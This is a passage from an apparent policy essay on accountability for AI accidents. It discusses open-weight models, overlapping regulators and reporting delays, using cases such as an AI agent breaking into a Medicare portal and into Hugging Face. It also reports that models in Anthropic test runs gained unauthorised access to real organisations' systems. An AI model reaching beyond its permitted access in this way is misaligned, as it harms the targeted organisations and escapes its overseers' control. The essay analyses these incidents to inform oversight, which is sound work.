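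Few members of the public can judge whether a sandbox is secure, but they can reasonably decide how soon a victim must be told, whether testers may connect a model without its filters to the open internet, and who should pay for any damage. Mengesha's scenario panel could include a few members of the public to consider these questions. They would have little influence if they couldn't see confidential plans or if the experts always outvoted them. Legislators have a stronger claim to speak for the public, and Payman's request shows that a single senator can get documents released.

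Some developers are outside these arrangements. The AI Security Institute has tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3. It assessed Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. The testers can publish such results, but DeepSeek, for example, did not sign the Seoul commitments and has no duty to reply. Chinese developers answer to the Chinese government, which regulates public AI services at home, but that does little to help an Australian agency or a British software maintainer.

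Open weights make the problem harder, whichever country a model comes from. If the agent in the Medicare portal had used a downloaded Chinese model, the model's developer would have had no logs to search and might never have known about the break-in. Services Australia would have received no email, and would have had to detect the break-in itself and then find whoever was running the agent.

Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that an internal supervisor can't control a model that anyone can download and run. The developer could still publish its decisions and clocks with each release. They hope that hospitals, governments and investors will refuse to deal with developers that won't answer basic questions. This could work on a company that sells to those customers, but they would have little leverage over one that gives its model away.

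### Can overlapping forums catch more than one regulator?

Supporters of the present arrangement reply that several overlapping forums can catch what a single regulator would miss. A lone regulator may lack money, misunderstand the technology or have the wrong legal definition. For instance, California's new AI law didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but the state's attorney general could still sue under an older law. Political scientists call a system with several partly independent decision-making centres polycentric, a term associated with the American political economist Elinor Ostrom.

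The reply is weak on detection. OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself, and the British institute's own monitoring raised the alarm in July. No minister, regulator or outside evaluator spotted either accident first. In the British case, the software maintainer and a suspicious member of the public, who opened the code in an isolated environment, also acted as informal checks. But the institute warned that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance.

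Overlap worked much better once a company had admitted to an accident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and found three incidents, and later a fourth, that it had missed, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It also urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. A regulator could have ordered every developer to do so, including unwilling ones.

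Several forums also helped establish what happened in Australia. Albanese made the breach public, ABC News obtained OpenAI's email, and Parliament got the government's correspondence. Each added something OpenAI might not have volunteered, but none could punish the company. The lawsuit OpenAI faces in California arose from a different accident.

Forums that depend on the same source of information also tend to fail together. If three forums each have an independent, even chance of catching an accident, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But if they all rely on the company to report it, and the company stays silent half the time, they will miss at least half of all accidents, however good they are. Inspections, monitoring by the owners of target systems, and protection for whistleblowers would help where a fourth such forum would not, because they don't depend on the company's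 decision to report.

With more forums, each office that hears about an accident may assume that another is dealing with it. Overlap would work better if one body in each country had the job of receiving the first report and passing it on quickly. That body would need a legal deadline that applied to developers, testers and government agencies alike, but no power over how companies train their models. News of the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Such a body could have removed most of the last 38 days, but the first 54 depended on how soon OpenAI looked.
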